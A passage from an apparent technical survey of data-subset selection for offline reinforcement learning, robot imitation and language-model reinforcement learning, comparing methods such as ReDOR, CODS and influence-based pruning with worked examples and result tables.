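The full method beats random choice by 4.5 points. Making the cut grow over time accounts for 2.0 points, and ranking separately instead of dividing adds 2.7 points when the cut grows. No version prefers early steps but otherwise chooses at random, so the experiment can't show how much that preference contributes without ranking.

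Maximum cuts of 10%, 20% and 30% each beat random choice on eight of the nine logs. The score rose from 41.1 to 50.1 on Hopper's medium-replay log and from 49.1 to 56.2 on Walker2d's medium-expert log. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, all three cuts did slightly worse than random choice, which scored 16.8. The best cut differed from log to log. The researchers suggest a larger cut when worse policies collected the data, because the states then need more correction.

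Once an analyst has the Q-function and densities, selection needs no further training, and the analyst can change the budget by drawing a different number of examples from the pool. However, learning the Q-function requires a full run of offline reinforcement learning on a log with rewards. That run also produces a strong policy, so the small subset is useful mainly for training more policies.

### Value as a poor stand-in for visits

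In the relabelled example log, dividing each state's value by its share of the log gives the following ranking.

| State | Value | Share of the log | Value divided by share | True state ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 0.03 | 333 | 11.1 |
| B | 9 | 0.06 | 150 | 5.6 |
| H | 12 | 0.37 | 32 | 0 |
| A | 8.1 | 0.30 | 27 | 1.1 |
| X | 2 | 0.24 | 8 | 0 |

Dividing by the share correctly moves C and B to the top, but H still ranks above A. With a budget of 40, selecting strictly by rank gives three examples from C, six from B, 31 from H and none from A. If the clone chooses at random at A, its average discounted return is 4.95, which is better than the 2.9 from top-Q selection but well below the 7.9 from 40 random examples.

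The algorithm as written avoids this mistake because its cut is so small. At the first time step, the log has 30 states at A and 37 at H. Even with a 20% cut, the least valuable fifth would all be copies of A, so the threshold would equal A's value and no copy would fall below it. Similarly, the density threshold would equal H's density. The method therefore removes nothing and chooses at random. In a continuous log, where small differences separate similar states, a 20% cut would remove 13 states like A if made by value, or 13 like H if made by density.

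Rarity is an imperfect criterion because a state may be rare through a sensor fault or an accident that no sensible policy would repeat. *Diversity Without Labels* (Hindel, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in choosing images, where matching a dataset's density under-samples its extremes and maximising coverage over-represents outliers. Removing only the most common fifth is a cautious compromise, since it doesn't seek out the rarest states.

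### Compressing a log into synthetic examples

Another option is to construct new examples instead of selecting logged ones. *Offline Behavior Distillation* (Lei, Zhang and Tao, 2024) introduced a method that turns a large log into a small set of synthetic state-action pairs. The set starts as a random sample from the log. The method trains a new policy network on the set for 100 steps, then measures the network's error on a batch from the relabelled log, weighting the error in each logged state by its Q-value. It traces that error back through all 100 training steps to find how to change each synthetic state and action to reduce it, then repeats the process with a new network.

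Lei and colleagues studied which logs compress well by reducing them to sets of 256 synthetic pairs. On Walker2d, as on HalfCheetah, the medium-expert log gave the better clone before compression, but the more varied medium-replay log gave the better one afterwards, scoring 55.0 against 42.1. The order also reversed on Hopper, where the medium-expert log led by 99.0 to 93.0 before compression and trailed by 38.7 to 40.9 after it.

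The researchers explain the reversal by how closely a clone can fit its data. A policy trained on 256 synthetic pairs still has a substantial error on the full log, so it resembles one trained on the full log but stopped early. To test this, they recorded the loss and return throughout training on the full logs, and measured both for policies trained on synthetic sets from successive stages of distillation. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, medium-expert data gave the better policy when the loss was low, and medium-replay data did when it was high. On Hopper, the curves for the two datasets were similar throughout.

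One theory divides states into *pivotal* states, which the expert visits, and *surrounding* states, which it doesn't. Medium-expert data mainly teach the cloned policy how to act in pivotal states. Varied data help it return from surrounding states to pivotal ones, which matters more when the policy often errs in pivotal states.

Their bound on the lost return combines the errors in both kinds of state. They illustrate it with two imaginary logs and episodes of 1,000 steps. A perfect fit to the first log leaves an error of 0.01 in pivotal states and a 0.5 probability of staying among surrounding states for another step. For the second log, the figures are 0.1 and 0.2. Compression adds the same error to all four numbers. The first log has the lower bound until the added error reaches about 0.07, and then the second does. The example illustrates why the order might reverse, but it can't be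 used to predict where, because both bounds at that point are about 48,000 times the largest reward and no policy can lose more than 2,000 times that reward.

In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the shapes of the paths in robot demonstrations and found that success first rose with variety and then fell. The best amount of variety was lower when the learner had more data or an easier task, which fits the distillation result that variety helps most when the clone is still making many errors. Success falls because different demonstrators may approach the same object along incompatible paths, and a clone can mix them up. Relabelling largely removes this problem because the actions in a relabelled log all come from one policy.

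### Weighting by state density

Lei and colleagues then changed the distillation objective to favour rare states. For each logged state $s$ with relabelled action $a$, the new objective weights the squared error of the policy's action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\frac{Q(s,a)}{d(s)^{\tau}}\,\big(\pi(s) - a\big)^{2}\right].$$

Here $d(s)$ is the estimated density of the state in the log, and $\tau$ controls how much extra weight the objective gives rare states. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the 2024 method. The researchers used $\tau = 0.1$, so a state 1,000 times rarer than another gets only twice the weight. They estimated the densities with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a probability density by transforming a simple distribution into the distribution of the data.

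Density weighting improved the score on all six medium and medium-expert logs tested, raising the average from 35.3 to 38.8. The best value of $\tau$ was 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.1 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d. But weighting did not make up for a lack of variety in the original log. The medium-expert logs with weighting scored 25.0 on HalfCheetah and 44.6 on Walker2d, about 10 points below the medium-replay logs without weighting.

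Synthetic examples use a budget more efficiently than selected ones. On the same six logs, 1,024 examples chosen by Stepwise Dual Ranking averaged 37.4, slightly less than 256 synthetic pairs, although the comparison is rough because the two studies trained differently. The synthetic pairs also depend somewhat on the network used to construct them, which had four layers. The average fell from 38.8 to 32.7 when the researchers trained a six-layer network on them, but changing the optimiser made little difference.

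To construct the synthetic set for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the procedure makes 50,000 adjustments, each after 100 training steps, for 5 million steps in total. Cloning a full log takes only 25,000 to 125,000 steps. Constructing the set is therefore worthwhile only for someone who will use it to train many policies, since each policy then needs only about 100 steps.

These synthetic pairs contain no rewards or next states, so a value-based learner can't use them. Gupta, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets*, construct complete transitions instead. They draw a set of Q-functions with random weights and adjust the synthetic transitions until each Q-function has nearly the same Bellman error on them as on the original log. The method requires no trained policy. For Q-functions that are linear in $d$ features, they prove that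 matching the errors of enough random Q-functions makes the errors match for every linear Q-function. The number required can grow exponentially with $d$, but it is about $d^2$ when the features are the sum of a state part and an action part.

In experiments with small neural networks, 20 random Q-functions were enough for the synthetic sets to beat random subsets of the same size on the simple control tasks Cartpole, Mountain Car and Acrobot. On Cartpole and Acrobot, the larger synthetic sets matched or beat the full log. Random or nearly random policies had collected the data, so the tests don't cover logs in which good behaviour is rare. The method also matches errors averaged over the log, so it weights each state by its frequency in the data. In the example, 37% of that average would come from H and 3% from C.

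## Choosing data for a learner that fits its own Q-function

A behavioural clone needs examples of good actions in the states it will visit. A value-based learner also uses examples of poor actions, from which it learns to give those actions a low value, and connecting transitions, which earn no reward themselves but lead towards one.

### Data that a clone can drop

Deleting the 24 A-left transitions from the example log improves a clone, because *right* is then the only action in its training data at A. But plain Q-learning loses its evidence that going left is worth 1.8. If its estimate for A-left, now unsupported by data, is above 8.1, the learner goes left, and nothing in the remaining log can correct the estimate.

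Deleting the three B-stop transitions can do more damage, because other transitions lead to B. If the network outputs 15 for B-stop, the next backup raises the value of A-right from 8.1 to 13.5. The policy then takes right at A and stop at B, which gives a return of 0.

A clone doesn't need the C-go transitions either, since C has only one action, but a value-based learner does, because they hold the only reward on the optimal path. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that when the data lack a state-action pair that the policy would reach, infinitely many wrong value functions fit the remaining data perfectly. Without C-go, values of 50 at C, 45 for B-go and 40.5 for A-right satisfy every remaining backup on the path, as do values of zero for all three.

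Carrying rewards backwards matters a great deal in the larger AntMaze mazes, where a learner has to stitch routes together. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), which introduced IQL, compared it with a one-step method that evaluates the behaviour policy and improves on it once. Across the four medium and large mazes, IQL, which backs values up repeatedly, scored 228.3 out of 400, and the one-step method scored 0.3.

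Poor data can even be more useful than expert data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, trained policies for three simulated robot-arm tasks that reward only success. One dataset came from a scripted expert, and another of the same size came from a noisy version of the script and included failed attempts. The table shows success rates. CQL was tuned on the expert data without any new trials.

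| Task | Clone, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Their theory gives a reason. When an episode's return is at most 1, the bound on a clone's loss contains the term $(C^{*}-1)H/2$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task, and more data of the same kind doesn't shrink that term. The main term for a pessimistic Q-learner is of order $\sqrt{C^{*}SH/N}$, which does shrink with more data. If the noisy data also cover the pairs that the optimal policy visits often, the Q-learner's bound grows with $\sqrt{H}$, while a clone's grows with $H$ even on expert data. Making the task 100 times longer then raises the Q-learner's bound tenfold and the clone's a hundredfold. Poor data without that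 coverage don't give the Q-learner this benefit.

### How pessimism and in-sample learning reduce the risk

Pessimism makes it safer to delete poor actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which trains Q-values to be lower bounds on the true ones. A learner that gives every unlogged action a value of 0 still goes right at A after the analyst deletes the A-left transitions. But it also gives 0 to a good action that the analyst deleted by mistake.

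Removing data also strengthens any count-based penalty, so a penalty tuned on the full log may be too strong for the subset. Kim and Oh reduce excessive pessimism with backups that span several logged steps. Their learner needs unbroken trajectory segments, which a subset of isolated transitions doesn't provide.

*In-sample learning* avoids the guesses about unlogged actions altogether. IQL fits a state value $V$ to the Q-values of logged actions by minimising

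$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\right|\,u^{2}\right],\qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

and then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average over the logged actions. At $\tau = 0.9$, an action better than $V$ counts nine times as much as one that is equally far below it, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best logged action. At B, where *go* is worth 9 and *stop* 0 and both are equally common, $V$ is $9\tau$. That is 6.3 at the setting Kostrikov and colleagues used for locomotion, 0.7, and 8.1 at their AntMaze setting, 0.9.

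Deleting B-stop raises $V$ at B to the correct 9, so an in-sample learner can do without poor actions almost as easily as a clone can. Deleting connecting transitions still harms the in-sample learner. The table compares three tabular learners on the example.

| Deleted | Clone | Plain Q-learning | In-sample learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-left | Always goes right at A | Goes left if its guess exceeds 8.1 | Goes right |
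| B-stop | Always goes on at B | Stops if its guess exceeds 9 | Goes on |
| B-go | Always stops at B | Must guess the value of going on | Values B at 0 and goes left at A |
| C-go | No change | Must guess the value of C | Must guess the value of C |

In the last row, a kept transition leads to a state with no kept transitions. This fragmentation also affects filters based on action ratios, and in-sample learning doesn't prevent it.

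### ReDOR: matching the gradient of the full log

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer May Be Better*, choose data by their effect on the Q-network. During training, each transition contributes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the change it makes to the network's parameters. If a small weighted subset produces the same total gradient as the full log, training on either should give nearly the same Q-function. Their method, ReDOR, looks for a subset $S$ and weights $w$ that minimise

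$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,g_i - \sum_{i\in D} g_i \Big\rVert + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^{2},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient from item $i$ and the last term discourages large weights.

Checking every possible subset would take too long, so ReDOR uses *orthogonal matching pursuit*, which adds the item whose gradient best aligns with the part of the total gradient that the subset doesn't yet reproduce. It then recalculates all the weights and repeats until the remaining error is small.

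Yang and colleagues adapt the procedure to offline reinforcement learning in four ways:

- They replace the usual Bellman target with the observed discounted return from each step onward, because Bellman targets move as the Q-function changes.
- They select whole trajectories, using the average gradient of each trajectory's steps.
- They repeat the selection in 50 rounds with Q-networks saved at different stages of training, and combine the results.
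- They restrict the selection to data above a return threshold, set at the top 50% of trajectories.

Gradient matching removes repetition effectively in the example. Suppose a table of Q-values starts at zero, with no return threshold and no penalty on weights. The procedure first selects an H episode, then one of the good episodes from A, then one that goes left. With suitable weights, the six transitions in these three episodes exactly reproduce the gradient of all 100 transitions. B-stop is not among the six because its return of 0 matches its starting Q-value, so it has no gradient. A later round with a different Q-function could add it.

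On AntMaze, Yang and colleagues trained IQL on their subsets and on two alternatives. One alternative, "Largest error", selects in a single pass the transitions with the largest Bellman errors.

| Maze and data | Random | Largest error | Full log | ReDOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 75.1 | 70.2 | 87.5 | 90.7 |
| Small, diverse | 46.3 | 44.7 | 62.2 | 76.7 |
| Medium, play | 59.3 | 60.3 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
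| Medium, diverse | 43.6 | 46.9 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Large, play | 3.7 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 46.0 |
| Large, diverse | 16.0 | 20.5 | 47.5 | 52.0 |

Training on the subset ReDOR selected gave higher scores than training on the full log on all six tasks. Random subsets scored low, especially in the large mazes, which is consistent with the view that stitching depends on a few connecting transitions.

On nine locomotion logs with added low-quality data, TD3+BC averaged 68.5 with ReDOR's subsets and 56.1 with those from the best of three methods borrowed from supervised learning. In ablations on such logs, replacing observed returns with ordinary Bellman targets lowered performance by 95% on Walker2d's expert log, and using a single round lowered it by more than 80% on Walker2d's medium log. Neither change had much effect on HalfCheetah.

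These ablations don't explain how training on a subset can beat training on the full log. A perfect gradient match would only reproduce the full-data result, so the improvement must come from deviating from that match. The return threshold is the most likely source, because it removes poor episodes, but neither ablation tests it. The theory doesn't explain the improvement either. It bounds the matching error at $5(\ln K + 2)$ times the best possible for $K$ groups of similar gradients, or about 21.5 times for ten groups, and part of the analysis assumes the Bellman targets that the method replaces.

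### CODS: adding the largest Bellman errors in rounds

Shihab and colleagues use a simpler score. The *Bellman error* of a transition is the gap between its current Q-value and its backup target,

$$\delta = \left|\,r + \gamma\,\hat V(s') - Q(s,a)\,\right|,$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is the next-state value that the chosen learner uses. Their method, CODS, works as follows:

1. Choose 2% of the log at random.
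2. Train the learner's Q-function on that subset.
3. Score every other transition and add those with the largest errors, up to 1.6% of the log.
4. Continue training on the larger subset, then score again, for five rounds in all.
5. Freeze the resulting 10% and train new policies on it from scratch.

The example shows why repeated scoring helps. Suppose the random start contains one transition each of H-go, A-left and X-go, the table starts at zero, and each round adds three transitions. After the first fit, C-go has an error of 10 and everything else has an error of zero, so the first round adds the three C-go transitions. Once the learner has fitted a value of 10 to C, the error of B-go rises to 9, and the second round adds the three B-go transitions. The third round adds three A-right transitions, whose error is now 8.1. Value therefore moves back along the optimal path one step per round.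 A single round that added nine transitions would have selected the three C-go transitions and filled the other six places arbitrarily.

Before the second round, B-go had a Bellman error of zero although its value was wrong by 9. Its estimate and its target were both far too low, and they agreed. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this cancellation in general. If $\Delta$ is the error in a value, then

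$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right],$$

before taking the absolute value. When every value is 5 too high and the discount is 0.9, each Bellman error is only 0.5.

In tests on data from a very noisy version of a Hopper expert, a network trained directly to minimise Bellman error reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.23, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. A network trained with ordinary repeated backups had a mean squared Bellman error of 170, yet its values were off by only 22%. A low Bellman error is therefore weak evidence that a transition is unimportant, although the tests compared whole value functions and so don't show that Bellman error ranks individual transitions badly.

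Shihab and colleagues tested CODS on the same 20 combinations of log and learner that they used to test random subsets. Every subset contains 10% of the original log. "Full pool" below means the 90% of each log that they didn't hold out for another purpose.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full pool | 80.5 |
| CODS | 77.7 |
| ReDOR | 73.0 |
| Return-based selection | 72.1 |
| Offline prioritised resampling | 70.9 |
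| Largest Bellman errors, one round | 68.0 |
| Even spread over states and actions | 66.1 |
| Random | 50.6 |

CODS keeps an average of 96.6% of the full pool's performance across twenty combinations of learner and data. The average excludes a twenty-first combination, TD3+BC on AntMaze, because the learner scored only 8.4 there even with the full pool. Every policy trained for a million updates, so a learner training on a subset saw each transition about nine times as often as one training on the full pool. On Walker2d's medium log with TD3+BC, matching the number of passes through the data instead of the number of updates lowered CODS's score from 78.5 to 75.6.

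Five rounds beat one by an average of 11.23 points across four of the combinations, with the subset size and the selection critic's total training held fixed. Ten rounds did no better than five. On the same four combinations, the average score rose steeply from 40.4 with a budget of 2% of the log to 56.8 at 5%, then more slowly to 61.2 at 10% and 63.5 at 20%, compared with 63.8 for the full pool.

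In the AntMaze logs, bottleneck transitions evidently matter for more than any reward they carry. Shihab and colleagues define a bottleneck as a cell of the maze whose removal would cut the start off from the goal. With CQL, CODS kept 27.4% of the transitions in bottlenecks and 31.8% of those with a reward, where random choice would keep 10%. Replacing the selected bottleneck transitions with others that matched them in reward, position within the episode and local density of states lowered the score from 58.0 to 49.7. Replacing the same number of transitions without regard to type lowered it only to 56.9. With IQL, the score fell from 63.4 to 57.0 after the matched bottleneck swap and to 62.5 after the swap that ignored type.

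Many different subsets work about equally well. Selections from different random starts shared roughly 60% of their transitions, but their scores varied far less than their contents. It matters more whether the algorithm whose Q-function selects the subset is also the one trained on it. When the two algorithms differed, training on the subset retained 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points less of the full-pool score than when they were the same.

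### Corrupted and duplicated data

A large Bellman error can mean that the learner has something left to learn or the record is wrong. Shihab and colleagues replaced some rewards in an AntMaze log with extreme values of random sign, then trained CQL on a selected 10% of the data. Their modified version of CODS capped the errors and took the median across several Q-networks.

| Corrupted rewards | Random | ReDOR | CODS | Modified CODS |
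|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 45.0 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 43.7 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 52.9 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 29.6 | 27.8 | 45.4 |

At 10% corruption, CODS loses half its score and drops below ReDOR. This may be because corrupted transitions make up 9% of the original log at that level, while CODS selects only 8% of the log based on error, so corrupted transitions alone could fill every round. Capping helps because an extreme reward can no longer outrank everything else, but the modified version still loses about a fifth of its score.

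Duplicates cause a milder problem. CODS calculates all errors before adding a batch, so copies of one badly predicted transition rank equally high and can enter together. With five copies of each common transition, the AntMaze score fell from 58.0 to 48.3. With a fifth of each batch reserved for transitions far from those already chosen, it fell only from 57.7 to 54.9. Removing exact duplicates and checking extreme rewards before selection can prevent much of this damage.

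### Why the studies disagree about ReDOR

ReDOR beats the full log in the original paper by Yang and colleagues, but it scored below the full log in all 20 combinations that Shihab and colleagues ran. The two papers differ most for IQL on the medium AntMaze "play" log, where Yang and colleagues report 80.3 for ReDOR and 71.2 for the full log, while Shihab and colleagues report 56.8 and 72.6.

Subset size may explain much of this. Shihab and colleagues fix the budget at 10%, whereas the original procedure adds trajectories until the gradient error is small, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many it keeps. Yang and colleagues' random subsets, which were the same size as ReDOR's, scored 59.3 on this log, or 83% of the full-data score. The random tenth in the CODS study reached only 23% of the full-data score, so the original subsets were probably much larger than a tenth of the log.

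The two studies also used different locomotion data. Yang and colleagues used the first release of D4RL and, in many of their tests, added low-quality data, which makes it easier for a selected subset to outscore the full log. Shihab and colleagues used a later release without additions. Kostrikov and colleagues note that learners generally score lower on the first release. These differences can't explain the AntMaze result, where the two full-data scores are nearly equal.

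The implementations may also differ, although Shihab and colleagues report that theirs scored within 0.4 points of the official ReDOR code on four combinations. They count 4.5 hours for ReDOR's selection on Walker2d's medium log, compared with 8 minutes in the original paper, perhaps because Yang and colleagues load saved Q-networks.

Another weakness of both comparisons with full data is that many of the full-data scores may come from an earlier paper. All six of Yang and colleagues' full-data AntMaze scores match, to the decimal, those that Kostrikov and colleagues published in 2021. So do 14 of the 20 full-pool scores in the CODS study, although Shihab and colleagues describe those as averages of ten new runs on nine-tenths of each log. So many exact matches would be very unlikely in independent runs. If the scores do come from the earlier paper, differences in code and tuning could account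 for some of ReDOR's lead over the full log, and the 96.6% for CODS is less certain than its precision suggests. The comparisons among subsets in each study don't depend on these scores. The strongest evidence for CODS is its lead over one-round selection.

### The shift remains

ReDOR and CODS both try to preserve what the learner would get from the whole log, rather than target the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. They therefore don't correct the difference between the log's visitation distribution and the optimal policy's.

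ReDOR's weights preserve the log's proportions. In the six-transition subset, the single H-go transition gets a weight of 37, so H has the same influence on training as it had in the full log. The return threshold can make the imbalance worse. Of the example's 67 episodes, the top half by return all start at H, so a threshold at that level would remove every episode that starts at A.

CODS did well in the example because the transitions on the optimal path happened to have large errors. Its 12 selected transitions include three each of A-right, B-go and C-go, which lowers the concentrability coefficient from 11.1 to 1.3. Suppose instead that H-go gives a reward of 0 or 24 with equal probability, rather than always 12. The average reward is unchanged, but no Q-value can predict the individual rewards, so the errors for H-go stay large however many copies the learner trains on. CODS would then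 choose H-go for all nine additions, and the subset would contain nothing from the optimal path.

A value-based learner can tolerate wrong proportions of state-action pairs better than missing pairs, provided that its network can fit all the data. A subset that keeps the important pairs may therefore train it nearly as well as the full log, even though the state shift remains. To reduce the shift too, an analyst could estimate visitation ratios on the full log and keep the transitions with high ratios. The analyst could also use the ratios to weight the policy's training while the Q-function learns from the broader subset. Offline prioritised resampling worked best with a similar split between policy and Q-function training, but neither the ReDOR nor the CODS study tests subset selection combined with visitation ratios.

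## Robot demonstrations and language-model traces

In simulated control tasks, every transition has a reward, and the state is usually a short list of numbers. Many newer datasets lack both of these features. A person steering a robot arm by remote control produces a demonstration without step-by-step rewards. A language model produces a *trace*, such as a chain of written reasoning or a series of commands and replies, and often the only reward comes from checking the final result. Anyone filtering such data needs a substitute for the return, the Q-function or both.

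### Scoring demonstrations by their influence

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses about ten successful demonstrations as a reference set. It scores each remaining demonstration with an *influence function*, which estimates how a model's error on the reference set would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical formula requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which takes too much computation for a large network, so the paper uses a simpler version.

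They first clone a policy $\pi$ from all the data. For each state and action, they compute the gradient of $\log\pi(a|s)$ with respect to the network's parameters and rescale it to length 1. Writing $g(s,a)$ for the result and $V$ for the reference set, the score is

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in V} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a).$$

A score of 1 means that training on a pair would change the network's weights in the same direction as training on some reference pair. The researchers average the scores over each demonstration, keep the highest-scoring demonstrations whole and train a new policy on them.

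In the example log, suppose the reference is one good episode from A, and the clone is a table with separate parameters for each state. A-right and B-go match the reference and score 1. A-left points directly away from A-right, but its product with B-go is 0 because the two pairs share no parameters, so its maximum product, and therefore its score, is 0. B-stop also scores 0. H, X and C have only one action each, so the clone has nothing to learn there and we can score them 0. The good episodes then average 0.67, episodes that go right and then stop average 0.5, and episodes through X or from H average 0. The three good episodes rank first, although the episodes from H have higher returns.

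The reference demonstrations stand in for the optimal policy. They begin where the task begins, so H gets no credit. The score doesn't account for how often a state occurs in the reference or the log, so it doesn't estimate the visitation ratio. It also can't identify good strategies missing from the reference set, unless the network happens to treat them like strategies in the set.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the policy's own trial runs to estimate each demonstration's influence on the expected return. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that scoring a full dataset this way takes about as much computation as training the policy, and that the scores can be noisy when there are few trial runs. Lee and colleagues point out that if all the trial runs succeed, this score sums the gradient comparisons over the reference set instead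 of taking the largest. In their tests, averaging the comparisons gave worse results than taking the maximum, perhaps because comparing a grasping movement with a reaching movement provides no useful information.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The simulated task was to put a drink can in a bin, and the data contained 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. Of the data the method kept, 99.4% came from successful attempts. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of trials, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method, which selects data with similar visual motion. This result required some prior knowledge, because Lee and colleagues knew that successful and failed attempts reached for the can in the same way and so removed the reaching movement from the reference demonstrations.

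On a real robot arm, they collected 60 successful and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana. *Quality over Quantity* gives these success rates for policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7% |
| 20 | 63.3% |
| 40 | 60.0% |
| 60 | 86.7% |
| All 100 | 36.7% |

Keeping 60 demonstrations raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, but keeping only 10 erased the gain. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to poorer coverage. With only three runs per setting and standard deviations of 9 to 27 points, the small difference between keeping 20 and keeping 40 is weak evidence that either is better. The best result came when the number kept equalled the number of successes, which an analyst usually won't know. The researchers suggest trying several sizes.

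A second robot test used a log of 80 demonstrations, none of them failures. They showed how to move a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum, and the aim was to move a banana. Training on all of them gave 36.7% success, and training on the half with the highest influence gave 93.3%. A competing method kept the half closest to the banana demonstrations in a learned feature space, and success fell to 20%. *DataMIL*, a study of selection from large robot datasets, also warns that naive selection can harm the policy.

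There is less evidence for data that nobody deliberately spoiled. Lee and colleagues applied their method to 200 attempts from DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations recorded in many different places. The task was to move a pen or pencil, and 133 attempts succeeded while 67 failed. About 75 to 80% of what the method kept came from successes, compared with about two-thirds for random selection. They didn't train a policy on the selected data.

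A simpler rule may do as well. In *Auditing Offline Demonstration Pruning for Online Robot Deployment*, a related influence score beat random pruning by 4.7 percentage points on a simulated can task, but removing the longest demonstrations did better. On a dataset of mixed quality, 260 of the 270 demonstrations that the length rule removed came from the worse operators. Length works there because the worse operators take longer, which may not be true of other tasks.

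### Fixed filters for a changing language model

A language model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning usually writes several answers to each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the advantage of an answer is its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the fraction $p$ of the answers that were right. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning-Zone Energy*, show that the variance of the gradient from one problem is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model solves the problem half the time.

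A fixed filter measures $p$ once, before training, and removes the problems that the model always or never solves, but $p$ changes during training. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem with each answer, all eight sampled answers will be wrong 85% of the time, so the filter will probably remove the problem, even if the model could solve it half the time a few hundred steps later. A problem that starts at 50% and rises to 95% stays in the set, although $p(1-p)$ has fallen by about four-fifths.

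The model generates new answers throughout training, so unlike the data in an offline log, they come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Only the choice of problems is out of date, because it reflects the model at the start of training.

Cui and colleagues instead recompute a score for each problem at every step:

$$E = (1-p_0)\times 4p(1-p)\times(1+0.3\,m).$$

Here $p_0$ is the success rate before training, and $m$ is the current rate minus a running average of earlier rates. The score favours problems that were hard at first, that the model now solves about half the time, and on which it is improving. At each step, the model trains on 40% of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on three harder test sets after training on the MATH dataset, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5-Math model.

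| Problems used for training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.6% | 47.5% |
| Random 40% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Fixed filter, never-solved removed | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| Fixed filter, always-solved removed | 34.9% | 47.1% |
| Fixed filter, both removed | 35.3% | 46.6% |
| Rescored at every step | 37.9% | 50.0% |

(The paper prints 46.5% for the larger model without never-solved problems, but the three scores behind it average 45.5%.)

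Cui and colleagues report that the gains from fixed filters levelled off during training. They describe all three filters as slightly better than training on all the data, but that is true only for the smaller model. Another method permanently removed a problem once the model's attempts at it were all right or all wrong. It did worse than any fixed filter, at 29.4% and 42.5%, so adapting to the current model doesn't help if deletions are permanent.

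These differences are less reliable than they look, because each figure is the best score from any point in training and one of the test sets, AMC23, has only 40 problems. The smaller model's gain on AMC23, from 57.5% to 65.0%, means it solved three more problems.

The method also softens its selection by adding noise from a standard Gumbel distribution to each score before ranking. This is equivalent to drawing problems with weights proportional to $e^{E}$, so at any draw, a problem with a score of 1 is only 2.7 times as likely to enter the batch as one with a score of 0. Low-scoring problems can therefore still be selected, much as reweighting keeps data that deletion would remove.

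A filter can also change more slowly, between training runs. In *CURATEEVO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites the data-selection code based on the trained agent's failures on held-out tasks, and training then restarts from the same base model. Over the first three rounds, average performance rose from 24.2 to 50.3 on human-annotated traces. The code also repairs traces, generates new ones and builds a memory for the agent to consult, so filtering accounts for only part of the gain. Performance fell when the researchers set the penalty on dataset size too high, and they attribute the drop to the loss of long traces and rare failures.

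Researchers have also applied influence scores to language models. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues prune reasoning traces by their estimated effect on accuracy. Within one family of models, they report better results than pruning by text probability or similarity. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Data Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, estimate influence off-policy to avoid generating new answers for each estimate.

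### Why CODS keeps whole traces

Shihab and colleagues adapted CODS, which adds data with large Bellman errors in each round, to two text tasks. ALFWorld is a simulated household where an agent types commands, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the data by making 16 attempts at each ALFWorld task and eight at each of 7,473 GSM8K problems.

In language-model traces, an action is one command or one line of reasoning, and the state is all the text before it. A transition from a simulated robot includes the full state, so it makes sense on its own, but a line such as "so she has 12 left" makes sense only with the earlier lines. Selecting individual steps or tokens can therefore remove the state an action depends on and the final result that shows whether the action helped.

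The adapted method caps extreme Bellman errors, then scores each trace by averaging its largest error with the mean of the largest fifth of its errors. It adds whole traces in order of score until it reaches 10% of the pool's action tokens, skipping any trace that doesn't fit.

| Training data | ALFWorld success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 76.4% | 54.8% |
| CODS, whole traces | 72.9% | 52.9% |
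| ReDOR, whole traces | 68.1% | 50.6% |
| CODS, separate steps | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest Bellman errors, one round | 64.7% | 49.8% |
| Random whole traces | 49.5% | 43.1% |

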